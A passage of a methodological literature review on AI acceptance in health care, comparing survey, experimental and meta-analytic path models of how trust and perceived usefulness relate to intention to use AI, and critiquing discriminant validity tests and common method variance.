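Choudhury, Shahsavar and Shamszare (2025), in *User Intent to Use DeekSeep for Healthcare Purposes*, tested a model with the opposite order on 556 users of DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese chatbot that became very popular in January 2025. A paid survey panel supplied roughly equal numbers of adults in India, the United Kingdom and the United States. All had used DeepSeek at least once in the previous two weeks, and 39% used it more than once a week.

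The respondents were therefore members of the public who had used DeepSeek, though not necessarily for health questions. The intention items covered health use, specifically whether people would take DeepSeek's health recommendations seriously and use it to interpret their clinical documents and understand minor health problems. The two usefulness items covered productivity and better decisions in general.

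The trust items were "I would trust DeepSeek completely", "DeepSeek generates reliable outputs" and "I believe in DeepSeek outcomes". The first describes near-blind trust, and the second is a belief about performance. Respondents answered on a four-point scale with no neutral option, so people without an opinion had to agree or disagree.

Choudhury and colleagues reasoned that users who see a tool improve their efficiency or give them relevant information will conclude that it deserves their confidence. They also expected an easy interface to give an impression of competence. The estimated paths were:

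- from usefulness to trust: 0.52
- from ease of use to trust: 0.36
- from trust to intention: 0.45
- from usefulness to intention: 0.17
- from ease of use to intention: 0.07, not significant

The indirect effect of usefulness through trust is 0.52 × 0.45, or 0.23, which is larger than the direct effect of 0.17. Trust is therefore a stronger mediator in this model than perceived benefit was in the Emirates study, whose model had trust influencing perceived benefit rather than the reverse. People who saw more risk in DeepSeek were less inclined to use it for health. The researchers also tested for nonlinear relationships and found that the link between usefulness and intention weakened slightly at high levels of usefulness.

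Choudhury and colleagues conclude that trust is a pivotal mediator and that making a chatbot easier to use will not lead people to use it for health unless the change also raises their confidence. They acknowledge that a survey at one point in time cannot settle the causal direction, but add that good model fit and sound theory strengthen the case for the direction they propose. The theory suits this sample because people who use a chatbot every week have results to judge it by. The argument from model fit is weaker because they did not compare their model with one in which trust comes first.

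Trust probably looks more important than it is because the questionnaire's trust and intention items overlap. Someone who agrees that DeepSeek's outputs are reliable, which counts as trust, almost has to agree to take its health recommendations seriously, which counts as intention. Some of the path coefficient of 0.45 may come from this overlap.

### Physicians in Türkiye

Cicin and Gürkan (2026), in *How physicians embrace AI*, also placed usefulness before trust, but they found a much smaller role for trust. They surveyed 414 physicians in 38 Turkish cities, reached by email and social media. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the physicians answered between June and September 2023, so their answers concern the AI of that time. Only 29% said their institution used any AI-based technology. The questionnaire did not define AI, and the researchers acknowledge that one physician may have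 been thinking of image analysis and another of a chatbot.

Their model combines TAM with the theory of planned behaviour, Ajzen's later version of the theory of reasoned action. The later version adds perceived behavioural control, a person's sense of being able to carry out the behaviour. In the combined model, each of five beliefs and attitudes is assumed to influence intention both directly and through trust. The trust items mostly concerned AI's competence. The researchers did not separately measure beliefs about benevolence or integrity, which had been central to trust in the online shop.

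| Starting point | Path to trust | Direct path to intention |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.171 | 0.284 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.277 | 0.058 (not significant) |
| Subjective norm | 0.237 | −0.045 (not significant) |
| Perceived behavioural control | 0.111 | −0.033 (not significant) |
| Attitude towards using AI | 0.038 (not significant) | 0.537 |
| Trust | – | 0.141 |

In their abstract, Cicin and Gürkan write that trust fully mediates the effects of usefulness and three other factors on intention. Their detailed results do not support this for usefulness. Its indirect effect through trust is 0.171 × 0.141, or 0.024, compared with a direct effect of 0.284, so about 8% of its total effect in this model is through trust. Later in the paper, they write more accurately that usefulness affects intention directly and, to a smaller extent, through trust.

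Trust and usefulness are more weakly related to intention in the table than in the raw correlations, which were 0.48 for trust and 0.71 for usefulness. The coefficients are smaller because the model also includes attitude, which correlated with intention at 0.79. Unlike the early versions of TAM, Cicin and Gürkan's model has no path from usefulness to attitude, so any effect usefulness has through attitude counts as an effect of attitude. The direct path of 0.284 may therefore understate how much usefulness matters. The same is true of trust if trust improves people's attitudes.

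The researchers then ran a simpler version in which a single TAM factor replaced usefulness and ease of use. Its path to trust, 0.186, was not significant. They suggest that physicians who find AI useful and easy to use may decide to use it without trusting it first, whereas social pressure and a sense of control work partly through trust. But the path behind this explanation is about as large as the significant one from usefulness alone, so the two versions differ more in the precision of their estimates than in their size.

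### Endoscopists and three stories about AI

An older survey asked about specific uses of AI rather than AI in general. Schulz, Lwin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the influence of attitudes, trust, and beliefs on endoscopists’ acceptance*, surveyed 164 clinicians in the Asia-Pacific region between November 2022 and January 2023. Almost all specialised in gastroenterology, the medicine of the digestive system, and many were senior. Two-thirds had already used AI at work. By then, some AI systems for colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, were well tested.

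The clinicians read three short stories. In the first, a colleague describes a colonoscopy in which an algorithm flagged a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. The colleague took an extra biopsy, and the algorithm was right. In the second story, the AI classifies polyps as needing treatment or not, and in the third it helps to remove one. After each story, the clinicians said whether they believed the colleague's report, thought an algorithm could sometimes outperform people at such a task, and would accept the method.

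The answers about the colleague's report formed a scale called belief, and the other two questions formed the acceptance scale. Separate questions measured trust, general attitude, and expectations of AI, such as fewer medical errors and better quality of care. These expectations are close to perceived usefulness. The trust items were conditional (for example, "If tested properly, the findings of AI can be trusted"), so a doctor could agree with them and still distrust every product on the market.

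Schulz and colleagues drew arrows from expectations to attitude, trust and belief, from attitude to trust and belief, and from trust and belief to acceptance. They report the effect of expectations on acceptance along each route, in the original units of the scales:

- through belief: 0.202
- through attitude and then belief: 0.142
- through trust: 0.093
- through attitude and then trust: 0.030

The two routes through trust add up to 0.123 of a total of 0.467, or about a quarter. The routes through belief account for the rest. But belief and acceptance correlated at 0.80, which is not surprising because both were measured with questions about the same three stories. An endoscopist who believes a colleague's account of an algorithm succeeding already partly believes that algorithms can succeed.

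The first version of the model also included a direct path from attitude to acceptance, but this path was small and not significant, and the model fitted well after the researchers removed it. They conclude that a favourable attitude to AI in general does not lead doctors to accept a particular tool unless they also trust AI and believe in that application. They recommend hands-on training and introductions by respected senior colleagues. The training advice is reasonable, but the survey did not test it. All three stories also described AI that worked, and doctors might respond differently to one in which the algorithm missed a cancer.

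### Trust beside usefulness among orthopaedic doctors

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Orthopedic Practice* (Baciu, Măciuceanu Zărnescu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes no causal link between trust and perceived usefulness. It surveyed 166 Romanian doctors in orthopaedics and traumatology, about a third of them still in training. The researchers sent the questionnaire to doctors they knew and asked them to pass it on, a method called snowball sampling, which tends to reach people with similar contacts and interests.

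These doctors had more experience with AI than the practitioners in the Emirates. Twelve per cent used AI tools frequently in their practice, 28% used them occasionally, and another 23% had tried them. When asked for the main barrier to AI in orthopaedics, 24% named a lack of knowledge and training, and 19% a lack of trust in the results.

Five items measured trust, covering the information and recommendations that AI gives, the reliability of its results, and whether the doctor would take its output into account in clinical decisions. The last of these is a willingness to rely on AI, while the others are mostly beliefs about it. In the model, trust is one of five predictors of attitude, and attitude alone predicts intention:

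- from perceived usefulness to attitude: 0.27
- from digital competencies to attitude: 0.22
- from perceived advantages over current methods to attitude: 0.21
- from trust to attitude: 0.18
- from perceived ease of use to attitude: 0.18
- from attitude to intention: 0.65

If the model's causal paths are correct, a difference of one standard deviation in trust goes with a difference of about 0.12 in intention (0.18 × 0.65), compared with about 0.18 for usefulness. The gap between the effects of the two beliefs is probably larger, because the perceived advantages scale measures much the same thing as usefulness, and the effect that one scale would have shown alone is split between the two.

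The five predictors together explained 83% of the variation in attitude, which is unusually high for a questionnaire. One question measured attitude and another measured intention, and Baciu and colleagues note that a single item may not capture the full complexity of either. They also warn that high trust can become a problem if doctors rely on AI too much and overlook its errors, a point few acceptance surveys raise.

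The researchers cite Cicin and Gürkan in support of their hypotheses, even though the Turkish model has an arrow from usefulness to trust and theirs does not. Their results cannot show which version is better, because a model without an arrow between two beliefs gives no estimate for it. Their software also reported a "nonlinear bivariate causality direction ratio", which uses the curvature of the relation behind each arrow to test whether the data support the opposite direction. The value was 1.000, the best possible, but it covers only the six arrows that the researchers drew, so it does not test the missing arrow either.

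### Transparency, explanations and knowledge

The first step of the sequence, from understanding to trust, gets less attention in these surveys. The study that comes closest to examining it is partly an experiment. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Doctors’ Information Quality on Patients’ Intentions* (2025), Liu, Wang and Peng showed 240 adults in China an introduction to an AI doctor and then a simulated online consultation. The patient had stomach pain and nausea after meals, and the AI doctor always diagnosed dyspepsia (indigestion).

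Liu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four combinations of transparency and argument quality. To vary transparency, they gave half of the participants a vague introduction and told the other half that developers had trained the system on hundreds of millions of real consultations and that it was more than 90% accurate, against less than 70% for human doctors at a first diagnosis. To vary argument quality, they had the AI doctor either give only its conclusion or also connect the symptoms to possible causes, such as too much stomach acid.

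Participants then rated the AI doctor's expertise, their trust in it, and their intention to let it diagnose them independently. By trust the researchers meant a rational judgment that the AI doctor is competent and reliable. Their path model gave these estimates:

- from transparency to perceived expertise: 0.157
- from argument quality to perceived expertise: 0.444
- from perceived expertise to trust: 0.845
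- from trust to intention: 0.679

Liu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of information raise intention, entirely through expertise and then trust. Multiplying the path coefficients gives an effect of 0.090 for transparency and about 0.25 for argument quality. Because they assigned people at random, the correlation between each change and intention estimates that change's total effect and provides a check on these figures. The correlation for argument quality is 0.256, which agrees well, but the one for transparency is 0.075 and not significant. The more detailed introduction made the AI doctor seem slightly more expert, but the experiment did not show that it made people more willing to use the AI doctor.

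The transparency condition is also an odd test of understanding, because people in it read mainly that the system was accurate, more so than human doctors. That is a reason to trust the system whether or not one understands how it works. People who read this detailed version did report understanding the AI doctor's principles better, with an average rating of 5.38 out of 7 compared with 4.73.

The argument condition resembles a real explanation more closely, and it had the larger effect. This result supports a link from explanations to trust, at least among people reading about another person's indigestion, but it does not show that trust came before usefulness. To check that participants had noticed the difference, the researchers asked whether the diagnosis was informative, helpful, valuable and persuasive. Those ratings rose from 4.23 to 5.62, so the explanation evidently made the diagnosis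 seem more useful as well as more trustworthy. Random assignment also does not establish the order of expertise, trust and intention, which participants rated one after another in the same session.

A Finnish survey from the same year gives reason to doubt that more knowledge always means more trust. Kauttonen, in *Trust and Acceptance Challenges in the Adoption of AI Applications*, asked 1,100 people to rate their trust in eight uses of AI in health care, from activity monitoring to robotic surgery, and their intention to use each one. The analysis used a machine learning model, rather than a path model, to predict the ratings from 33 facts about each person. A second method estimated how much each fact contributed to the predictions.

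Views of AI were most positive among people who rated their own knowledge of it as moderate, and less positive among those who thought they knew very little or a great deal. An ordinary path coefficient would miss this inverted U because it assumes a straight line, so the rise and fall would partly cancel out. The pattern would make sense if a little knowledge removes vague fears and more knowledge reveals real weaknesses. But these are self-ratings, and in the Emirates they were a poor guide to what people knew.

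Kauttonen also found that respondents' general attitudes to technology, use of technology and personality predicted their trust and intention to use AI better than the specific AI application did. This is consistent with a general liking for technology influencing both trust and perceived usefulness. Surveys only about "AI" therefore need careful interpretation. If people answer similarly about an activity tracker and a surgical robot, their answers may depend more on their own attitudes than on the device.

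### Social influence among Vietnamese medical students

One of the earliest surveys does not fit any version of the sequence well. In *Determinants of Intention to Use Artificial Intelligence-Based Diagnosis Support System*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) surveyed 211 medical students in Vietnam, with an average age of 21, between December 2019 and February 2020. Medical schools in Vietnam did not teach AI at the time and hospitals hardly used it, so the researchers assumed that none of the students had worked with an AI diagnostic system.

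The study measured initial trust with two items and intention to use AI with one. In its model, which starts from UTAUT, performance expectancy, effort expectancy and social influence affect initial trust. Those three factors, initial trust and fear of being replaced by AI all affect intention.

Social influence (path coefficient 0.574) and effort expectancy (0.201) predicted trust, but performance expectancy did not significantly predict it. Only social influence predicted intention (0.527). Trust and performance expectancy did not significantly predict intention, although an earlier survey of Chinese physicians had found that both mattered.

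Students who expected more from the AI also tended to trust it more (r = 0.49). But they also tended to say that people important to them wanted them to use it, and that it would be easy to use. The published figures imply that about 0.39 of the correlation runs through social influence (0.679 × 0.574) and 0.14 through effort expectancy (0.694 × 0.201). That leaves about −0.04 for performance expectancy itself, which is effectively zero.

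Tran and colleagues did not expect this result and attribute it to the students' inexperience. In their view, people who have never used a system and have seen little clinical diagnosis depend on the opinions of senior doctors and on what they read in the media. Senior doctors' opinions would then be a common cause of trust, expected performance and intention. This explanation may not apply to working doctors. In the Turkish survey, the subjective norm, the nearest equivalent, had no direct path to physicians' intentions.

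The sample of 211 people was also small for a model with so many related predictors. The three UTAUT beliefs correlated with one another at 0.67 to 0.69. With this much overlap, a sample of that size cannot provide precise estimates of each belief's separate effect, and a moderate effect could easily fail to reach significance.

### The arrows side by side

The table gives the paths relevant to the order of trust and usefulness, omitting the Finnish survey, which had no paths. The coefficients are not directly comparable across rows because each depends on which other predictors the researchers included and how they worded the items.

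| Study | Respondents | Arrows between trust and usefulness (or nearest belief) | Arrows to intention (or nearest outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsalloum and colleagues | 182 practitioners, United Arab Emirates, 2024 | Trust → benefit 0.19 | Trust → acceptance 0.45; benefit → acceptance 0.17 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 556 DeepSeek users, India, UK and US | Usefulness → trust 0.52 | Trust 0.45; usefulness 0.17 |
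| Cicin and Gürkan | 414 physicians, Türkiye, 2023 | Usefulness → trust 0.17 | Trust 0.14; usefulness 0.28 |
| Schulz and colleagues | 164 gastroenterology clinicians, Asia-Pacific, 2022–23 | Expectations → trust, directly and through attitude | Expectations → acceptance: 0.12 through trust, 0.34 through belief (unstandardised) |
| Tran and colleagues | 211 medical students, Vietnam, 2019–20 | Performance expectancy → trust, not significant | Social influence 0.53; trust and performance expectancy not significant |
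| Baciu and colleagues | 166 orthopaedic doctors, Romania, 2026 | None drawn | Trust → attitude 0.18; usefulness → attitude 0.27; attitude → intention 0.65 |
| Liu and colleagues | 240 adults, China (experiment) | Perceived expertise → trust 0.85 | Trust 0.68 |

In the two surveys that report paths from both trust and usefulness to intention itself, the trust path is larger among DeepSeek users and the usefulness path is larger among Turkish physicians. Experience may explain the difference, since all the DeepSeek users had tried the product and most of the physicians worked where there was no AI. But the two groups also differed in profession, country, questionnaire and year.

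None of the six survey teams that used path models tested a different order of the variables on their own data. Schulz and colleagues came closest by comparing their model with and without one arrow, but they did not reverse any arrows. All six teams had the data to fit a second model that reversed the arrow between trust and usefulness, or added one where it was missing.

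## Meta-analyses of the surveys

Meta-analysts pool correlations from many surveys rather than path coefficients, because a path coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the model. In the Turkish survey of physicians, a different set of predictors would have changed trust's path coefficient of 0.14 but not its correlation of 0.48 with intention. Meta-analysts who want a path model fit it to the pooled correlations.

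### How researchers pool correlations

The simplest pooled correlation is an average weighted by sample size. If a survey of 100 nurses finds a correlation of 0.40 between trust and intention, and a survey of 300 doctors finds 0.70, the weighted average is (100 × 0.40 + 300 × 0.70) / 400, or 0.625.

The true correlation may differ between nurses and doctors, however, so meta-analysts often use a random-effects model. This model assumes that the true correlation varies across settings, and it estimates both the average and the spread.

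Some meta-analysts also correct for unreliable measurement, as full structural equation models do. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, usually Cronbach's alphas:

corrected r = r / √(alpha₁ × alpha₂)

In the Vietnamese student survey, Tran and colleagues reported alphas between 0.738 and 0.909. Correcting for unreliability would raise an observed correlation of 0.50 to 0.55 if both scales had the highest of these alphas, and to 0.68 if both had the lowest. The survey also measured intention with a single item, which has no alpha, so a meta-analyst would have to assume its reliability.

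The correction adjusts only for random measurement error. If a trust scale includes a question that is really about usefulness, that overlap raises the correlation between trust and usefulness, and the correction enlarges the whole correlation, including the part caused by the overlap.

### Trust and usefulness as predictors of intention

Dingel and colleagues pooled surveys of health care practitioners and medical students to see which beliefs are associated with the intention to use AI decision support. Their searches, last run in November 2023, returned 7,731 results, and 17 studies met the inclusion criteria. These studies contained 18 separate samples and 3,871 people. Seven studies dealt with purely diagnostic systems. Eleven of the 17 studies came from Asia, including six from China, and only one came from the United States.

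| Predictor | Samples | Pooled correlation with intention | After correction | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| Performance expectancy | 16 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.82 |
| Social influence | 15 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.80 |
| Facilitating conditions | 6 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.33 to 0.99 |
| Attitude | 9 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| Effort expectancy | 15 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.83 |
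| Personal innovativeness | 5 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Perceived risk | 10 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.45 to 0.02 |
| AI anxiety | 3 | −0.37 | −0.41 | −0.81 to −0.01 |

The correction raises the correlation between trust and intention by about a tenth, which increases the variation they share from 44% (0.66 squared) to 53%. The correlation for attitude rises by almost a quarter, presumably because the surveys measured attitude less reliably.

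The credibility interval is the range in which the true correlation should fall in about 80% of settings. For effort expectancy, it runs from a weak relation to a very strong one. A confidence interval instead shows how uncertain the average correlation is. Trust's lead over performance expectancy is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.63 to 0.82 for trust, 0.59 to 0.73 for performance expectancy) and the two averages come from partly different samples.

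Dingel and colleagues then estimated how much each predictor contributes when several are in the same regression. Because the predictors correlate, much of the variation they explain is shared, so the researchers used relative weight analysis, which divides all the explained variation among the predictors, including the shared part. UTAUT's four predictors together explained 50% of the variation in intention. Performance expectancy accounted for 31% of this explained variation, social influence for 28%, facilitating conditions for 26% and effort expectancy for 15%.

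The researchers could not test all nine predictors together because too few surveys had measured them all, so they added two at a time to UTAUT's predictors. Trust accounted for the largest share of the explained variation, 29% to 35%, in all three models that included it. The researchers write that performance expectancy ranked second in all three, but in their tables facilitating conditions ranked slightly ahead of it in two, and the third model did not include facilitating conditions.

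These weights overstate trust's distinct contribution. The model with trust and perceived risk credits trust with 20 percentage points of the variation in intention. But adding both predictors to UTAUT's four raised the total explained by only 10 points, from 50% to 60%. The original four therefore already explained at least half of the variation credited to trust.

Overlap of this kind can produce odd coefficients. Effort expectancy correlates positively with intention, but its regression coefficient was negative in two of the models that included trust. Trust can likewise have a small path coefficient despite a large correlation. In *Determinants of AI Adoption in Saudi Arabian Healthcare Institutions*, a 2026 survey, the coefficient was 0.019 for trust and 0.505 for awareness and knowledge of AI. The Saudi model held eight other predictors fixed, so its result does not contradict a pooled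 correlation of 0.73.

The moderators explained little of the variation between studies. Ease of use mattered more for purely diagnostic systems (a corrected correlation of 0.72 with intention) than for systems that also recommend treatment (0.41). Social influence mattered less in samples with older practitioners, the opposite of UTAUT's prediction, though only four samples reported age. Too few studies provided data on occupation, whether use was voluntary, or experience with the system.

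The lack of evidence on users' experience is the most serious gap for ranking the beliefs, because usefulness comes first mainly among people who have used a system. Dingel and colleagues suggest that initial trust may matter a great deal while a hospital is introducing a system and less once it is established. They could not test this, and only three of their samples linked intention to actual use.

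### The link from explanations to trust

Comprehension is not among the nine predictors. The nearest pooled evidence comes from *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of AI in general. It found an average correlation of 0.194 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.210) between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. The relation is positive but weak, as explainability and trust share less than 4% of their variation.

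Publication bias does not seem to explain the positive result. The researchers used a funnel plot, which graphs each study's result against its precision. The plot was roughly symmetrical, whereas one side would look empty if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

Users may not understand even an explainable system, because a radiologist can ignore or misread an explanation. The average might also be weak because it combines explanations that reassured users with explanations that exposed a system's faults.

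### How researchers build a pooled path model

Meta-analyses that add arrows between the concepts work in two stages. Researchers first pool a correlation for every pair of concepts, which gives them a complete table. They then fit a path model to that table, much as they would to the correlations from a single survey. No study has to measure every concept, because one survey can supply the correlation between trust and usefulness and another the correlation between usefulness and intention.

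Anton, Oesterreich and colleagues (2022), in *Painting A Holistic Picture of Trust in and Adoption of Conversational Agents*, printed such a table. They pooled 45 studies with 13,786 observations on chatbots and voice assistants, most of them outside medicine. These are the correlations between the four main concepts:

- usefulness and intention: 0.63 (33 studies)
- trust and usefulness: 0.61 (10 studies)
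- ease of use and usefulness: 0.57 (33 studies)
- ease of use and intention: 0.51 (28 studies)
- trust and ease of use: 0.50 (10 studies)
- trust and intention: 0.48 (12 studies)

A weakness of the method is that the figures come from different numbers of studies. More than three times as many studies contributed to the link between usefulness and intention as to the link between trust and usefulness. The table therefore combines different groups of people, and the model may not describe any one of them accurately.

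Anton and colleagues based the direction of their paths on Gefen and colleagues' model of online shopping, so in their model trust influences perceived usefulness. The paths from trust to usefulness and from usefulness to intention both had coefficients of 0.44. The direct path from trust to intention was 0.13 and not significant. They concluded that trust affects intention entirely through usefulness, with an indirect effect of 0.19.

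Anton and colleagues think a direct effect may be missing because people mostly use these assistants for simple tasks, such as turning lights on and off. They did not correct for unreliability, so their 0.48 for trust and intention should be compared with Dingel and colleagues' uncorrected 0.66 in medicine. The higher figure in medicine fits their explanation, since trust may matter more where a mistake can harm a patient, although the respondents and questionnaires also differed.

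### A pooled model with usefulness before trust

*The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis on medical AI, pooling 55 samples with 32,829 health care students and professionals. Their model uses the opposite order, placing performance expectancy and effort expectancy before trust, and both affect intention directly as well as through trust. They submitted the manuscript to a journal in July 2026, and no later version had appeared by early December.

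| Predictor | Direct path to intention | Indirect effect through trust |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | 0.312 | 0.100 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.184 | 0.119 |

In the pooled results, trust mediates about a quarter of the total effect of performance expectancy (0.100 of 0.412) and about two-fifths of the total effect of effort expectancy. In the individual surveys, the corresponding share for usefulness was about 8% among the Turkish physicians and more than half among the DeepSeek users.

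Perceived risk had no significant direct path to intention (−0.075, interval −0.260 to 0.115). Pham and colleagues conclude that risk is not an insurmountable barrier and that it seems to matter less once people trust the institution and the algorithm. But the interval is also consistent with a moderate negative effect. The direct path holds trust fixed, so it excludes any effect that risk has on intention by lowering trust. Dingel and colleagues, who did not adjust for other variables, found a weak negative correlation of −0.21.

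The paths did not differ significantly between students and practising professionals (p = 0.777), and Pham and colleagues infer that the psychological preconditions for accepting AI appear to be universal. This inference goes further than the test allows, because the variation among the studies could easily hide a real difference. The comparison also does not fill the gap that Dingel and colleagues left on experience, since a student may have used AI more than a senior consultant has.

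Both syntheses find that trust helps to predict intention even when other beliefs are in the model. Dingel and colleagues treat trust and performance expectancy as parallel predictors with no path between them, whereas Pham and colleagues draw a path from performance expectancy to trust, reversing the usual sequence. Pham and colleagues' model fitted the pooled correlations almost perfectly, but it had only one degree of freedom, so there was only one way the data could have contradicted it. Good fit also could not show that performance expectancy comes before trust, because a model with the path reversed can fit equally well.

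### Variation between studies

Pham and colleagues also report I², the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between the studies in people, products or questionnaires rather than from chance. It ranged from 97.4% to 99.2% across the pooled correlations.

Large samples raise I² because they reduce the variation due to chance, so a high I² does not by itself show how widely the true correlations vary. With samples averaging about 600 people, chance would make observed correlations vary around a true value of 0.50 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.03. An I² of 97.4% then implies that the true correlations themselves have a standard deviation of about 0.19. In one setting out of five, the correlation would be below 0.26 or above 0.74. A hospital would therefore learn little from the average alone about how closely trust and intention are related among its own staff.

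This variation also limits precision. A single survey of 32,829 people could estimate a path to within about 0.01, but Pham and colleagues' interval for the path from performance expectancy to intention runs from 0.185 to 0.425. When settings differ, precision depends mainly on the number of samples, and this meta-analysis had 55. Pooling still estimates the average better than one survey can, and it also shows how much results vary between settings, which a single survey cannot do.

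Pooling leaves other errors unchanged. If answering questions about trust and intention in one sitting raises the correlation between the two by 0.10 in every survey, the pooled correlation will also be 0.10 too high, and adding more surveys will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. All the studies that Pham and colleagues pooled were cross-sectional, as were most of those in Dingel and colleagues' analysis.

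Dingel and colleagues also checked for publication bias by adding studies to the average in order of precision, starting with the most precise. Several relationships grew stronger as less precise studies were added, which suggests that weak results from small surveys may be missing from the literature. The changes were too small to alter their conclusions.

### Rival orders in the same data

A third pooled path model also puts usefulness first. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies of AI in general. Its preprint reports 36,403 participants and path coefficients of 0.75 from perceived usefulness to trust and 0.43 from trust to intention.

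The model unusually treats perceived usefulness and performance expectancy as separate concepts, although the second is UTAUT's name for the first. In the model, perceived usefulness works through trust, and performance expectancy works through attitude. Since a survey normally follows either TAM or UTAUT, the two routes may partly reflect which questionnaire the researchers chose. The data were also sparse. A complete table for the five concepts has ten correlations, so 43 complete tables would have contained 430, but the synthesis had only 110.

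No meta-analysis appears to have fitted both causal orders, trust to usefulness and usefulness to trust, to the same pooled correlations and compared them. Anton and colleagues' published correlations allow a rough comparison if privacy risk, which they also included, is left out. Regressing usefulness on trust and ease of use gives path coefficients of 0.43 and 0.35, almost exactly what they reported. Regressing trust on usefulness and ease of use gives a coefficient of 0.48 for usefulness, so the path from usefulness to trust is about as strong as the path from trust to usefulness.

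The paths into intention are the same in both versions, but trust appears more important when it comes before usefulness. In that version, trust has an indirect effect of 0.19 through usefulness, in addition to its direct path of 0.13, which was not significant. When usefulness comes first, trust has only the direct path, and the total effect of usefulness rises from 0.44 to about 0.50. A developer who accepted the first version would have reason to work on trust to make the assistant seem useful, while the second version would favour working on usefulness directly.

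## Whether questionnaires measure trust and usefulness separately

The causal order of trust and perceived usefulness matters only if they are different beliefs and the questionnaires measure them separately. If a trust scale partly measures usefulness, the two scores will correlate even when neither belief affects the other, and the estimated path between them will partly reflect this overlap.

### Items from published surveys

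The first three items below are examples that Dingel and colleagues quote in their meta-analysis, and the next three come from Schulz and colleagues' survey of endoscopists. In *Trust and Distrust as Artifacts of Language*, Gefen, Fresneda and Larsen (2020) reused the last item, a trust item from research on online shopping.

| Item | Scale | What else it may measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI could provide a "completely accurate diagnosis assistant service" | Initial trust | Expected performance |
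| Recommendations from the AI care pathway "are reliable" | Trust | Expected performance |
| "There is a possibility of malfunction and performance failure" | Perceived risk | Lack of trust |
| "There will be fewer medical errors" | Expectations of AI | Belief that AI is accurate |
| "If tested properly, the findings of AI can be trusted" | Trust | Confidence in testing |
| An algorithm can sometimes "perform better than human beings" | Acceptance | Expected performance |
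| The online shop "provides good service" | Trust | Usefulness |

Rewording the questionnaire items cannot easily remove this overlap between trust and usefulness. The trust items that differ most clearly from usefulness are about honesty and good intentions, which are qualities that don't fit software well.

### Tests of discriminant validity

Two scales have discriminant validity if they measure different things. Acceptance researchers usually check this with two statistics.

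Under the Fornell-Larcker criterion, a concept should share more variation with its own items than with any other concept. The test uses the average variance extracted, which is the average share of the variation in a scale's items that the underlying concept explains. The square root of this average should be larger than the scale's correlation with any other scale.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between scales with correlations within them:

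HTMT = average r between the two scales' items / √(average r within scale 1 × average r within scale 2)

If items about the same belief correlate at 0.60, and each trust item correlates at 0.24 with each usefulness item, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) is 0.24 / 0.60, or 0.40. This estimates the correlation between the two beliefs without random error. Researchers usually want a value below 0.85, although some accept values up to 0.90.

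Cicin and Gürkan reported both statistics for their Turkish physicians. The square roots of the average variance extracted were 0.793 for trust and 0.898 for usefulness, well above the correlation of 0.446 between the two scales, and the HTMT was 0.512. The physicians clearly distinguished between trust and usefulness in their answers. Attitude and intention were harder to separate, with an HTMT of 0.858, although the researchers wrote that every value was below 0.85.

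The published correlations and alphas allow a similar check for the endoscopists. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between expectations and trust from 0.62 to 0.73, which is high but still below the usual limits for treating two scales as distinct. The same correction raises the correlation between belief in a colleague's story and acceptance of the method from 0.80 to 0.98. Belief and acceptance can therefore hardly count as separate stages, yet most of the effect of expectations on acceptance in that study was mediated by belief.

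Researchers don't always apply the limits strictly. *Acceptance of Technological Innovations in Emergency Departments*, a 2026 survey, used the looser limit of 0.90, and all its values fell below it. Two AI surveys outside medicine made the same mistake as the Turkish one. *Factors influencing intention to use AI in business decision making* reported that all values were below 0.85, but its table includes 0.888 and 0.935. *AI expectation violations and learner engagement in EFL contexts* described a value of 0.872 as below 0.85, for a pair of scales that included one on trust.

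Even a correctly applied test can miss overlap. In the example above, suppose that one of the four trust items really measures usefulness. The average correlation between the scales rises to 0.33, the average within the trust scale falls to 0.42, and the HTMT becomes 0.33 / √(0.42 × 0.60), or 0.66. That is well below the 0.85 cutoff, and the trust scale still has an acceptable alpha of 0.74. But the estimated correlation between the two beliefs is now 0.66, when the true value is 0.40. A factor analysis, which groups items by how people answer them, would probably expose this item by placing it with the usefulness items. An item that partly measures both beliefs is harder to detect.

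### Common method variance

Answers can also correlate because they come from the same person, questionnaire and moment. If two radiologists hold the same beliefs about the software but one habitually ticks higher numbers, her trust and usefulness scores will both be higher than her colleague's. Mood and a wish to appear modern or consistent can have similar effects. Researchers call the result common method variance.

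Suppose that the true correlation between the two beliefs is 0.40. In each score, 70% of the variation comes from the belief, 10% from an answering style that affects both scales equally, and 20% from random error. The correlation between the scores is then:

0.70 × 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.38

Style has added 0.10, but random error has hidden the increase. If the beliefs were unrelated, the scores would still correlate at 0.10.

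The usual correction for unreliability then makes the estimate less accurate. A person's response style is consistent from item to item, so Cronbach's alpha includes it as reliable variation and comes to 0.80. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.38 by 0.80 gives 0.475, almost a fifth above the true value. Structural equation models and meta-analyses that correct for random error can overestimate correlations in the same way.

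Many surveys report Harman's single-factor test, in which the researcher puts every item into one factor analysis and checks whether a single factor explains more than half of the variation. If none does, the researcher concludes that common method variance is not a serious problem. But a response style that accounts for a tenth of the variation can distort a correlation without producing such a factor. The test can also indicate a problem where there is none, since several beliefs that are truly correlated may produce one large factor.

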